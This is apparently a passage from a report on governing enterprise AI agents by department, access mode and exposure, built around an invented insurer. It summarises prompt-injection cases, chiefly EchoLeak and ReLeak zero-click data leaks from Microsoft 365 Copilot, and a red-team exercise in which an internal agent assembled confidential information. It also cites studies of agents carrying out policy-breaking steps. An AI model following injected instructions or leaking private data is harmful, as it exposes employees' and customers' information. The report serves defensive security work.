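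That mechanism is real, since it is another case of the confused-deputy problem. But Wing Security gives no figures showing that shared agents cause more harm than others, and part of the risk it describes comes from poor management. A shared agent with a named owner and a short list of permissions could be safer than a personal agent that inherits a finance director's access.

Wing Security is also more confident than Mogull about vendors' agents. It considers accountability for them clear because the vendor owns them, while Mogull stresses how little a customer can see or control. These views can both be true, because a contract can make a vendor responsible for an agent without giving the customer a way to stop it.

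### Sorting by the rules that two agents share

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort relationships between agents into three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can impose any control. Under federated governance, agents from several organisations interact under agreed rules, so each organisation controls its own agents and the agreement covers what passes between them. In an open environment, agents interact with unfamiliar agents under no shared authority, and some controls depend on public infrastructure that nobody has yet built at scale.

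The tier can change without any change to the organisation's own agent. For example, Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, whose negotiators are currently people. If a supplier started using an agent under a standing agreement, the two agents would be under federated governance. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly place a system in the singular tier because they assume the customer or supplier on the other side is human.

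A service that customers' agents use can fall into different tiers, depending on the customer. If the customer has logged in, accepted the terms of use and can be relied on to follow them, the environment may be federated. If the customer is anonymous or unreliable, it is open. The study even places some document-processing agents in open environments, because a customer may have used an agent to write the documents.

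In this scheme, an "organisation" can be any unit with its own governing authority, including a division or a team, so two departments in one company may need a federated arrangement if they run their agents under separate rules. The tiers are useful for showing where an organisation's control ends, but not for labelling a full inventory of agents, because an agent that never interacts with other agents has no tier, and one that deals with agents from both its own organisation and unknown parties has two.

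### Four agents in six schemes

Four of the insurer's agents illustrate the differences. Three are the agents whose register entries appeared earlier, and the fourth is the claims payment agent, which has its own account and runs in the insurer's cloud. The placements are this report's own, based on each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Claims summariser | Claims payment agent | Policy assistant | Broker inbox assistant |
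|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five questions | Hybrid | Inter-departmental | External-facing | Outside |
| Microsoft | Zone 2 | Zone 3 | Zone 3 | No clear zone |
| Ping Identity | Managed: workforce assistant | Managed: digital worker | Managed: consumer assistant | Unmanaged |
| Mogull | Enterprise, on behalf of a user | Enterprise, with its own identity | SaaS | SaaS, acting for a user |
| Wing Security | Organisational | Organisational | Organisational, though a poor fit | Personal or third-party |
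| Reid and colleagues | Open, if claimants' agents write to it | Singular, if linked only to the insurer's agents | Open, if unknown customers' agents use it | Open, if strangers' agents email it |

The broker inbox assistant is the hardest to classify. It works for one employee with that employee's permissions, so under Wing Security's scheme it is a personal agent and therefore the easiest kind to govern. But a vendor supplies and controls it, so it could equally be a third-party agent. "Unmanaged" is the most accurate of the competing labels.

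The policy assistant has a different label in each scheme, and both labels are correct. It is "managed" in Ping Identity's scheme because the insurer writes its instructions, and "SaaS" in Mogull's because it runs on a vendor's platform, which controls how it gets its identity. The insurer can therefore change what the assistant is supposed to do more easily than how it logs in.

Most of the schemes classify the claims summariser without considering the outside letters it reads. Reid and colleagues' tiers take the letters into account only if an agent may have written them, but a claimant can hide an instruction in a letter without using an agent. Only Microsoft's zones and the five questions put the claims payment agent in a different category from an ordinary departmental agent. The identity and ownership schemes would not show that a mistake in claims could result in a payment from finance.

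### Whether inside and outside still differ

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* challenges this way of classifying agents. Security teams have traditionally had one set of procedures for suppliers and another for employees who might misuse their access, but the paper argues that agents have erased the difference. A vendor's chatbot becomes an insider once a token lets it read customer data, and an internal assistant with enough keys can move between systems as a vendor's product would.

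The argument is strongest when agents call each other. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor's support agent gets access to a company's customer database to handle tickets. It then looks up employees' roles through the company's own HR agent, which links the two sets of data without anyone's approval. Palo Alto Networks calls this kind of inherited access "recursive trust". A list that shows the vendor's agent as external and the HR agent as internal would be correct but would omit the path between them.

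Security specialists had already stopped assuming that internal users and devices were trustworthy. *Zero Trust Architecture*, written for NIST by Rose, Borchert and colleagues, defines zero trust as granting no trust to a user account or device solely because of where it is or who owns it. Palo Alto Networks applies the idea to agents, recommending that each have its own verifiable identity and minimal permissions, and that the organisation be able to revoke its access at once.

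Microsoft disagrees in *Building trustworthy AI*, insisting that the boundary between inside and outside "absolutely still matters" and that what has changed is the pace. It doesn't develop the point much further. Reid and colleagues give a better reason: when an agent's dealings cross an organisational boundary, who can apply a control changes. The insurer can rewrite the claims summariser's instructions, test a new version and switch the summariser off. It can withdraw the broker inbox assistant's token, but only the vendor can change how that assistant treats a suspicious email.

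Palo Alto Networks' advice reflects this difference. Its questions for vendors include whether they can provide a full record of their agents' actions and what they could do immediately if an agent went rogue. Its questions for internal teams include who is accountable for each agent and how they revoke its credentials. An organisation can act on its internal teams' answers itself, but acting on a vendor's answers depends on the vendor's cooperation or what the contract requires.

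Both companies sell products that fit their arguments. Palo Alto Networks owns the identity-security company CyberArk, and Microsoft sells the platform on which it wants companies to enforce their rules. Still, their positions conflict less than they seem to. Zero trust concerns whether an agent has earned access, and Palo Alto Networks is right that being internal is no reason to grant it. The category shows who can impose each control and who has to be asked, so an organisation would be misusing it if it gave departmental agents lighter checks because they were "inside".

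The line between departments is weaker than the line between the insurer and a vendor, because a chief executive can overrule both the head of claims and the head of finance, while nobody at the insurer can overrule a vendor. But the claims department normally can't change the finance system's rules. If the claims payment agent needs a lower payment limit, somebody in finance has to set it.

### The insurer sorts its 40 agents twice

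The insurer first sorts its agents by name and department. It classifies an agent as external if its name mentions customers or brokers, or if a customer-service team owns it. It classifies agents that IT describes as company-wide as inter-departmental, and assigns the rest to the department that uses them. The sorting takes an afternoon and produces 30 departmental agents, 5 inter-departmental and 5 external.

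The insurer then asks the five questions about each agent. In this invented example, 22 of the 40 move.

| First sort | Second sort | Agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental | Departmental | 11 | No change |
| Departmental | Inter-departmental | 6 | They use another department's systems |
| Departmental | Hybrid | 7 | Six read outsiders' content; one sends filings to a regulator |
| Departmental | External-facing | 2 | Outsiders have a route for instructing them |
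| Departmental | Outside | 4 | Vendors control their instructions |
| Inter-departmental | Departmental | 1 | It uses only HR's systems |
| Inter-departmental | Inter-departmental | 3 | No change |
| Inter-departmental | Hybrid | 1 | It reads public web pages |
| External | Hybrid | 1 | Only staff instruct it, but it sends letters to customers |
| External | External-facing | 3 | No change, apart from the more exact label |
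| External | Outside | 1 | No change, apart from the more exact label |

The new totals are 12 departmental agents, 9 inter-departmental, 9 hybrid, 5 external-facing and 5 outside. The number of agents that connect across the company's outer boundary has risen from 5 to 19, although the agents themselves have not changed.

Seven agents move because of outside content, the most common reason. They include the claims summariser, an invoice matcher that reads suppliers' invoices, and the two coding agents from developers' laptops, which read public code. Without the content question, six of the seven would have stayed departmental and one inter-departmental. Another six agents, including the claims payment agent and an underwriting assistant that looks up past claims, move because they work in a second department's systems.

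Two agents are external-facing, although their departments thought of them as internal. One sorts requests for claims staff that arrive in a shared mailbox, which accepts email from anyone. The other is the compliance team's complaints router. Customers cannot contact it directly, but the policy assistant passes their requests to it.

Of the four departmental agents that become outside agents, two are features of rented software and two are apps that employees connected to their email or files. The insurer does govern two other features of rented software, because it writes their instructions and the suppliers can't change them without its agreement.

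Two agents move to a narrower category. The company-wide leave assistant has users in every department but works entirely within HR's systems, so it becomes departmental. The agent that sends letters to customers moves from external to hybrid because only staff can instruct it.

The insurer originally put the broker inbox assistant in the external group because of its name. The grouping happened to be right, but for a different reason: the assistant works for an employee and brokers can't instruct it, but a vendor governs it, which makes it an outside agent. If the insurer had kept the single label "external", this assistant would have stayed in the same group as the policy assistant, which the insurer can change whenever it likes.

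The five outside agents all belong to vendors. Customers' own assistants may also be using the policy assistant through the website's chat, but they come and go, and the insurer has no entries for them and can't rely on them to identify themselves. Reid and colleagues point out that even if a company offers agents a separate entrance, an undeclared agent can still use the one meant for people.

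## Keeping an agent within one department

Twelve of the insurer's 40 agents are departmental, but an agent's permissions can extend well beyond its department's work. Keeping an agent within its department requires five decisions: whose permissions it uses, which data it can read, which tools it has, who can call it, and what it can send out. The choice between delegated access and access under the agent's own identity comes first because it determines how much the other four decisions have to restrict the agent.

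The insurer's leave assistant is a good test case because all 3,000 employees can use it and it works with personal records. It answers questions about leave and submits leave requests in the HR system.

### The two access modes in four products

Salesforce builds its employee agents around delegated access. Its training unit *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* describes an agent that works under the login of the person it is helping, so a manager and an employee can use the same agent and each see only what their role permits. Salesforce concludes that such an agent won't violate security boundaries. That conclusion depends on the roles being set correctly, and it covers only what data the user can see, not what a stranger's text might get the agent to do with that data.

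ServiceNow, whose software handles internal requests to departments such as IT and HR, offers both modes. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* calls delegated access, the default, "dynamic user". The alternative is an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles, for agents that would fail as dynamic users because they need higher privileges than their callers have. An agent running as an AI user works even when a user with lower privileges calls it, which also makes it a possible confused deputy.

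Workday, which sells HR and finance software, separates agent modes by how the work starts. According to its *Agent Security*, an agent in delegate mode acts on a user's request, for example to book a day off, while an agent in ambient mode runs on a schedule or after an event. In delegate mode, an agent can do only what both the user's permissions and its own enabled skills allow. An agent with only a leave skill therefore can't change salaries, even for a payroll manager who has permission to change them, and an agent with a salary skill can't change them for a clerk without that permission.

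Glean sells workplace search and agents that connect to other companies' software. Its agents normally use the caller's identity, but Glean's *Agent identity* explains how an administrator can give an agent a service credential instead.

| Product | Caller's permissions | Agent's own account | Further limit on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce employee agents | Standard arrangement | Not used | The user's role |
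| ServiceNow | "Dynamic user", the default | "AI user" with fixed roles | A filter on the roles a dynamic user passes on |
| Workday | Delegate mode | Ambient mode | In delegate mode, the agent's enabled skills |
| Glean | The default | Service credential | The scope an administrator sets for the credential |

Glean makes three arguments for giving an agent its own account: logs can separate the agent's actions from the user's, permissions can fit the task, and scheduled work doesn't stop when a user's token expires. Delegated access can also produce clear records, which weakens the first argument. Workday, for example, logs the agent as the party that acted and the user as the person it acted for. The problem Glean describes comes from Glean's own default, which logs the agent as the user.

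The argument about scheduled work is stronger, because a nightly job has no caller whose permissions it could use, and if it runs on the token of the employee who set it up, it may stop when that employee leaves. An organisation can also mix modes within one agent. Glean applies service credentials tool by tool, so an agent can perform one step under its own account and wait for a person to approve another.

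### The leave assistant and 3,000 staff records

The two modes fail in different ways. As an illustration with invented numbers for the leave assistant, suppose every employee may open their own HR record, managers may also open their direct reports' records, and ten HR advisers may open all 3,000. The table gives the number of records the assistant can open for different callers. In the middle column, the insurer uses a role filter like ServiceNow's to stop the assistant from inheriting the HR adviser role.

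| Caller | Caller's permissions | Caller's permissions without the HR role | Shared HR account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with no reports | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Manager with 12 direct reports | 13 | 13 | 3,000 |
| HR adviser with no reports | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |

If the assistant runs with each caller's own permissions, the ten advisers are the weak point. When an adviser asks how many days of leave they have left, the assistant gets access to everyone's records, although it needs only the adviser's own. Glean warns of the same problem with executives. The role filter solves it here, but it also stops advisers from using the assistant to look up other people's leave. For that, they would have to use the HR system directly or a separate agent that only advisers can call.

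With the shared account, any of 3,000 callers could reach any of 3,000 records, which gives 9 million possible combinations of caller and record. There are about 36,000 with the callers' own permissions and about 6,000 with the filter. An employee who asks the agent about a colleague's sick leave might get an answer, and the HR system would not flag the request because the shared account has permission to read the record.

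Restricting the tool that looks up records is better than telling the model to discuss only the caller's own leave, which would not create a security boundary. If the model supplies the employee number, it can supply a colleague's. The software around the model can prevent this by taking the number from the caller's login, so the tool returns only the caller's record regardless of the model's output. The tool's account can still read all 3,000 records, so a fault in the tool or a stolen credential would expose them.

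Reducing what the account can read limits that damage. If each HR record has 40 fields and the assistant needs four of them, removing access to the rest cuts the maximum exposure from 120,000 items to 12,000. The four fields might cover leave balances and dates but not the medical reasons for an absence.

The best choice for the leave assistant is to use the caller's permissions with the HR role filtered out. A separate account would suit a related job, such as sending a weekly reminder to employees with unused leave, because nobody instructs the agent while it runs. For the same reason, Workday sets no rules about who may converse with an ambient agent. Someone still has to control who can change or trigger the job.

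### Data that too many employees can open

Delegated access protects files only as well as employees' existing permissions do, and many employees can open files they were never meant to see. Suppose an HR adviser saved a spreadsheet of long-term absences in a folder open to the whole company. Nobody noticed, because nobody had a reason to look there. An assistant that searches every file an employee can open may find the spreadsheet when that employee asks an ordinary question about sick leave. The role filter won't block it, because the ordinary employee role already gives access to the folder.

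Before connecting an agent to shared files, the department should look for folders that too many people can open and give the agent a list of approved sources. The leave assistant needs only the leave policy and the HR system's leave records, so it does not need to search shared drives. A short list also protects against folders that someone shares too widely later.

Combining data can create a further problem even if every permission is correct. tianpan.co's *Internal AI Tools vs. External AI Products*, an essay on safety engineering, notes that an assistant can combine salary data with performance reviews, or draw a sensitive conclusion from several harmless facts. Companies usually label documents individually as internal or confidential, and those labels don't cover what an agent writes after reading many documents. The essay proposes classifying the output separately. That is hard to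 do for every answer, so it is often simpler not to give one agent both sets of data.

### Tools, callers and outgoing data

The list of tools should be short, like the list of sources. The leave assistant needs one tool to look up a balance and another to submit a request. It doesn't need one that approves requests, since the manager does that in the HR system. Chen, a ServiceNow employee writing on the company's community site, recommends a supervised mode for tools that can do more harm, in which a person oversees the tool's actions.

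Deciding who may call an agent is separate from deciding what it may do. ServiceNow warns that customers often confuse the two. Its access control lists determine who can start an agent, while the agent's identity and the role filter determine what it can do once started. A company could restrict an agent to HR staff and still give it too much access. Workday checks both who is calling the agent and what the agent may do. For example, a recruiting agent that creates job requisitions can be available only to the recruiters' group. Other employees can't use that skill even if they have permission to create requisitions themselves.

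The defaults need checking too. On newly activated ServiceNow systems, nobody can call an agent until an administrator creates a rule allowing it. Upgrading an older system doesn't add this protection, so an administrator has to switch it on. ServiceNow also requires the caller, or the AI user, to satisfy the access rules of every component attached to an agent, even those the task doesn't use. Attaching one restricted tool can therefore stop the agent from working for most employees. An administrator in a hurry might fix this by running the agent as an AI user with broad access, but removing the tool would be safer.

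Whether an agent can send data out is decided last because the risk depends on the earlier choices. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the "lethal trifecta" rule of thumb that an agent becomes much more dangerous when it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. One proposed safeguard is never to allow all three together.

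The leave assistant has access only to private data. The insurer's claims summariser has private data and reads untrusted letters, so it should have no way of sending anything out. The broker inbox assistant has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum suggests several ways to limit such an agent, including accepting email only from trusted senders and sending it only to approved recipients. A request for a web page can also carry data to someone else's server, so the agent's network access needs limits too.

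### EchoLeak and its successors

Correct permissions don't protect an agent from malicious instructions in the text it reads. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. An outsider could send an employee a specially written email that caused Copilot to disclose internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the researchers, who named the flaw EchoLeak, told Microsoft in January and published the details in June, after the fix.

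Text from a stranger crossed the company's outer boundary and acted as an instruction, and private data could cross it in the other direction. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* explains that the attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's Microsoft 365 data. According to SC Media, this could include Outlook email, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats. Delegated access did not prevent the leak, because the employee was allowed to open that material. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and expects it to affect other assistants too.

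The public record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists different severity scores for the flaw. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Much of the gap arises because Microsoft, unlike the US database, judged that the flaw could affect resources beyond the vulnerable component's own security authority. Microsoft also allowed for a small risk of altered data. Both rated the risk to confidentiality as high.

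Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, but that Copilot's default configuration had very likely put most organisations at risk. Aim Labs also says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. That setting creates a security boundary by keeping strangers' text away from the model, but it also means the assistant can't help much with customers' messages. Aim Labs belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's own score supports its view that the flaw was serious.

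On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways an email could make Copilot leak data without a click. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. ReLeak is in one respect more worrying than EchoLeak, because a block described in Microsoft's documentation failed. The block was supposed to stop outgoing traffic from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, and a customer relying on the documentation would have counted it as a security boundary.

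*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports the researchers' verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) describes SearchLeak, which required one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records a flaw that a Microsoft employee found in Copilot's Business Chat. Microsoft has dealt with both of these 2026 flaws.

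Researchers found these flaws before any known attacker used them, so the cases aren't evidence of how often such leaks happen. Fixing one route has left others open, as one would expect from David C's argument about prompt injection. Customers can't fix Copilot, but they can choose which mailboxes and files it reads.

Copilot isn't a departmental agent, and an agent that reads outsiders' email would be hybrid under the five questions. But outside text can also reach an agent that seems purely internal. An employee may attach a doctor's letter to a sick leave request, and if the leave assistant reads attachments, it takes in text that an outsider wrote. tianpan.co gives the example of an engineer's assistant that can query a live database and reads support tickets, where a customer could hide an instruction.

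### Whether internal agents can run under looser rules

Many organisations apply lighter rules to internal agents than to customer-facing ones. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the agent-security company Token Security, defends this practice in a March 2026 article for Information Security Buzz. Apelblat argues that internal agents work with known data and trusted users, usually aren't exposed to the whole internet, and produce work that staff can check by hand. Apelblat adds that strict rules from the start would discourage useful experiments. On this view, a company can manage with an informal register and usage guidelines, and can even give an agent broad permissions for a limited time.

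The Frontier Model Forum independently agrees that agents dealing with the public are more exposed to untrusted input. It also observes that some technically skilled employees are better able than others to judge an agent's risks. But it doesn't conclude that internal agents need fewer controls, and it warns that these agents can pose insider threats.

tianpan.co argues that most companies have the matter backwards. A customer-facing chatbot may have access only to the customer's own data, while an internal assistant may be able to read customer records, financial forecasts and staff files. Internal mistakes are also harder to notice. Customers complain about a wrong answer, but a wrong figure from an internal agent can end up in a board presentation without anyone checking it.

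The essay's numbers are less convincing than its reasoning. It says that 88 per cent of organisations reported security incidents involving agents, and that most incidents did not come through customer-facing products, but it gives no data for the second claim. Even if internal agents account for most incidents, this could be because companies have more of them.

Anyone on the insurer's website can use its policy assistant, but the assistant can look up only the signed-in customer's policy. The leave assistant serves only employees, but with a shared HR account it could read 3,000 personal records. It is less likely than the policy assistant to meet an attacker, but a single failure could expose far more data, because having trusted users doesn't limit what an agent can reach.

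Human review is a weaker safeguard than Apelblat's argument suggests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some users ignore or click through approval requests, which can create an illusion of oversight. Employees can catch a wrong leave balance because they have some idea of the right one, but they are much less likely to notice data leaving by a route the agent doesn't display, as in the Copilot cases.

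The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. Apelblat's detailed proposal restricts experimental agents to test or synthetic data and requires each to have a registered owner. Production agents get scoped credentials, continuous monitoring and tests by simulated attackers. An internal agent that works with real staff records every day would count as a production agent under that scheme. tianpan.co recommends different priorities for the two kinds of agent, concentrating on input and output checks for external products and on access and credentials for internal ones.

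HR can therefore change the leave assistant's wording without a formal release process, tolerate an occasional clumsy answer, and try out new versions on invented records with little paperwork. Once the agent uses real data, however, these looser rules don't justify broader permissions, untested outgoing connections or the lack of an owner. Internal use may not reduce legal duties either. As tianpan.co points out, an AI system that makes employment decisions counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act even if only the employer uses it.

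### Signs that an agent has outgrown its department

A series of small improvements can extend a departmental agent's work beyond its department. Salesforce recommends starting with a small task and adding to it, and its implementation guide plans four versions of a sales agent for a fictional maker of medical devices. The first creates sales opportunities and follow-up tasks. The third also creates and updates quotes, and the fourth suggests pricing strategies from customer data and past deals. Each step is reasonable, but a quote is a commitment to a customer, and in many companies the sales department doesn't set prices alone. Permissions that suited the first version need to be reviewed by the time the third is introduced.

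For the leave assistant, any of these changes would move it out of the departmental category:

| Change | New category |
|---|---|
| It checks the operations department's shift rotas before submitting a request | Inter-departmental |
| It reads doctors' letters that employees attach | Hybrid |
| It sends absence details to an outside occupational health service | Hybrid |
| Former employees can ask it about unpaid leave | External-facing |
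| The HR software vendor takes control of its instructions | Outside |

Some of these changes are easy to miss because nobody edits the agent. If the HR system starts accepting attachments, the agent's existing search tool may begin returning them. Another department's agent may start calling the leave assistant, which lets people HR never considered use it indirectly. Someone may also propose offering a successful internal agent to customers, which Apelblat describes as a growing trend. Apelblat recommends issuing new credentials and auditing permissions first.

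Failed requests are another sign that an agent may be outgrowing its department. If the leave assistant keeps trying to open rotas that its callers can't read, employees probably want it to do work that crosses departments. Switching it to a more powerful account would stop the errors, but it would also give HR's agent access to the operations department's data without that department's agreement. An agent needs reclassifying once its owner can no longer approve a change alone, such as when the head of HR has to ask the head of operations what the assistant may read.

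## Letting an agent work across departments

Nine of the insurer's 40 agents work across departments. One of them, the onboarding agent, prepares for each new employee's first day. It reads the employee's details in the HR system, arranges a login and laptop with IT, and gets finance to set up their pay.

The insurer could give one agent access to all three departments' systems, or it could keep an agent in each department and have them pass work to each other. The first design can give an agent powers that no employee has. The second divides those powers among the agents, but information and authority can be lost or misdirected each time one agent passes work to another.

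### One agent or several

A single agent has all the information about a job in one place. When the onboarding agent orders a laptop, the start date from the HR record is already in its context, so no other agent has to pass it on. Mistakes are also easier to trace. Reid and colleagues consider it trivial to identify the agent behind an outcome when there is only one, whereas in a chain investigators have to piece events together from several agents' records. The drawback is that one agent holds three departments' data and permissions, so an attacker who tricks it can use all of them.

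When each department has its own agent, HR's agent requests a login from IT's agent instead of creating one. IT sets the rules for its agent and can switch it off without asking HR. Someone who tricks IT's agent can't open salary records directly, though they may be able to get HR's agent to open them. Microsoft, which sells software for building agents this way, describes a bank whose loan department has its own agent for mortgage applications. In Microsoft's own website assistant, a main agent coordinates sub-agents for subjects such as pricing and trials.

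Dividing work among several agents adds little protection if they log in with the same service account, because they all have the same access. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* that separating components creates an enforceable security boundary only if their credentials, privileges and failures are also separate.

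A single agent is reasonable when it needs only a few fields and operations from each department. Separate agents make more sense when one department holds data that the others must not see, such as disciplinary records. Routine work may not need an agent at all, and Reid and colleagues advise checking first whether a fixed workflow could do the job. Most onboarding steps are the same for every new starter, so ordinary software could create the standard login and leave the agent only the unusual cases. Each step moved into ordinary software removes a permission from the agent.

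### Permissions that no employee has

The quickest way to get an onboarding agent working is to give it the roles of the people who used to do the job. Suppose an HR coordinator's role allows 14 operations, an IT administrator's 18 and a payroll clerk's 11, with no overlap. The agent can then perform all 43 operations, although each department approved only one existing role and no one approved the agent holding all three.

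Companies often deliberately split a sensitive job between departments. At the insurer, HR coordinators can create employee records and payroll clerks can enter bank details, so it takes two people to invent an employee and pay them a salary. An agent with all three roles could do this alone, even by accident. If it failed to find a new starter's record and created a second one, the insurer might pay the same person twice.

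The number of combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. Pairing each operation in one department with each operation in another gives 604 pairs (14 × 18 + 14 × 11 + 18 × 11), and no single employee could carry out both operations in any pair. Most pairs are harmless, but few people will check all 604 for the harmful ones.

Running the agent with its caller's permissions prevents this accumulation, but it may also keep the agent from doing its job. The HR coordinator who calls it can't create logins or payroll entries, so the agent can't either. Somebody is then likely to give the agent its own account with broad permissions.

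### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

An agent can also reveal confidential information by combining records that aren't confidential themselves. Suppose the onboarding agent finds a laptop order for a new head of claims who starts in March, and the staff directory shows that the insurer already has a head of claims. Many employees can see the order or the directory. But if a technician asks who the laptop is for and the agent explains that the new starter is replacing the current head, it may have disclosed a confidential dismissal.

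*The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (CIO.com, 2026) describes a red-team exercise in which a tester, playing the attacker, worked with an internal IT-support agent. The agent could read support tickets, policy documents and the staff directory, and it could draft replies but not send them. Within two hours, a routine access request had led to a chain of steps that reconstructed a reorganisation still in progress, which nobody involved had clearance to discuss. Every step was within policy, and the tester found no misconfigured permission.

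This is one person's account. It does not name the company or the model and includes no transcript, so readers cannot judge how much the tester steered the agent or how accurate the agent's picture of the reorganisation was. But the mechanism is well known. Intelligence and privacy specialists call it the mosaic effect, and ordinary access reviews miss it because they examine one system at a time.

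The article argues that human hesitation used to provide some protection, because an analyst might have stopped before running a dozen sensitive searches in a row. That is plausible, although curious employees have always pieced information together too. An agent mainly makes this quicker, and it may do it for someone who never meant to pry. The article also recommends designing the system to separate reading from acting. The exercise shows why that helps, since an agent that could only draft replies could not send its conclusions to anyone else.

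### Data used for a new purpose

Some combinations of data are a problem even if nobody outside the company learns anything. Under the principle of purpose limitation in EU and UK data-protection law, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not use it in ways incompatible with them, unless an exception applies, such as the person's consent to the new use.

Suppose a new employee once claimed for a back injury under one of the insurer's own policies, and the claims department holds the medical report it collected to settle that claim. If the onboarding agent can search claim files, it might find the report and warn the new manager to expect absences, or help the employee by ordering a better chair. In both cases the insurer would be using claims data to manage an employee, and the agent's permission to open the file would not make that lawful.

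The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, raised this problem in a January 2026 report on agentic AI. The risks it identified include organisations defining purposes too broadly so that agents can take on open-ended tasks, and agents processing more personal information than a task needs. It also said that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they use.

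A purpose has to be narrow enough to exclude some uses of data. "Supporting HR" would cover almost anything the onboarding agent did with a medical report, while "preparing accounts, equipment and pay for a person who has accepted a job" would rule out searching that person's old claims. The insurer can record a purpose for each data source in its register and then remove the sources that don't fit.

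### Rules that only one department has on record

An agent may break a rule because only another department has a record of it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call this a context-fragmented violation. Each agent's step looks acceptable given the information it has, but together the steps break the organisation's policy. In their example, a research department's agent logs that it has fixed a bug in "Titan", a project covered by a non-disclosure agreement. Marketing's agent reads the log and drafts an email telling customers about the improvement. The research agent was allowed to log the fix, and marketing's agent had no information showing that the name was secret.

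Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, prove that no check using only marketing's information can reliably prevent this. To marketing, a log entry about a secret project can look exactly like one about an ordinary project, so the check has to treat them the same.

They then tested how often models would go ahead. They wrote 200 synthetic workflows, 160 of which broke a policy, for 17 agents in what they call seven organisational domains. Each agent's instructions covered only the data rules its own department would realistically know. The agents received tasks to carry out, and their tools returned no information about policy.

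| Model | Share of the 160 policy-breaking cases in which it went ahead |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% |

The high rates are partly a result of the design, because an agent can't follow a rule it has never received. The differences between models are more informative. Some usually held back and others almost never did, although all of them lacked the same information. A model that holds back may also refuse legitimate tasks, but Wu and Gong don't report how many of the 40 such tasks each model refused.

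The exact percentages deserve little weight. Wu and Gong also publish rates for each type of violation, which for Claude Opus 4.6 work out at about 4 per cent overall instead of 13.8. Their list of agents shows 14 domains, not seven. They conclude that violations concentrate where data crosses between departments, but they give no separate figures for data that stays within one. The experiment still supports the modest conclusion that a company can't count on a model's caution to enforce rules the model hasn't been given.

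### What goes wrong when agents hand over work

A second experiment tested whether separate agents can finish a job together. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments, including HR, IT and an approval centre. The agents used eight systems for work such as IT tickets, HR cases, email and code. Each agent had its own identity token for each system, and the servers rejected calls without a valid one. An agent that needed something from another department had to ask an agent in that department.

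The researchers gave 12 models 300 tasks. Two-thirds of the tasks were operational, such as updating an HR case and arranging a meeting about it. In the rest, agents had to approve or reject requests under company policy. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53 per cent, GPT-5.4 42 per cent, and most of the others did worse.

Individual agents did much better than the company as a whole. Strong models often succeeded in more than 80 per cent of the roles. In operational tasks with several stages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78 per cent of the stages but only half of the tasks. Much of the gap arises because a job succeeds only if every part of it does. If a job needs three agents and each independently succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the job succeeds about 61 per cent of the time.

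Many failures happened at the handoffs. Agents left out a necessary request to a colleague, made it too early, or didn't pass on the file or text that the next agent needed. Some failures left lasting damage. When agents couldn't find the record they were supposed to update, they sometimes created a new one, like the duplicate employee in the onboarding example.

The benchmark measures completed work but not leaks, so it can't show whether separate agents are safer. It also can't show whether they get more done than one broadly permitted agent, because the researchers didn't run the same tasks with one. Three models judged by majority vote whether each agent had done its part, and all three were among the models or model families under test. Stronger models released since both experiments would probably complete more tasks, but they would still lack any information that another department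 hadn't shared.

Reid and colleagues give a broader list of ten risk factors for when one organisation governs all the agents. A risk factor makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. The examples in the table are invented for the insurer.

| Risk factor | How it could affect onboarding |
|---|---|
| Agents exchange free text | HR's agent writes "usual setup, starts Monday", and IT's agent picks the wrong Monday |
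| Nobody checks the whole task | Every agent reports success, but the new starter can't log in |
| Agents share a model | A checking agent repeats the first agent's mistake |
| Models tend to conform | An agent drops a correct objection because two others disagree |
| Developers train models for one user at a time | An agent handling two new starters puts one's salary in the other's welcome email |
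| Instructions leave room for interpretation | "Give them what they need" results in administrator rights |
| Agents delegate to each other | IT's agent treats a request from HR's agent as already approved |
| Records are scattered | No single log explains why a new starter has the wrong access |
| Agents act faster than people can review | Sixty new starters in one month produce hundreds of approval requests |
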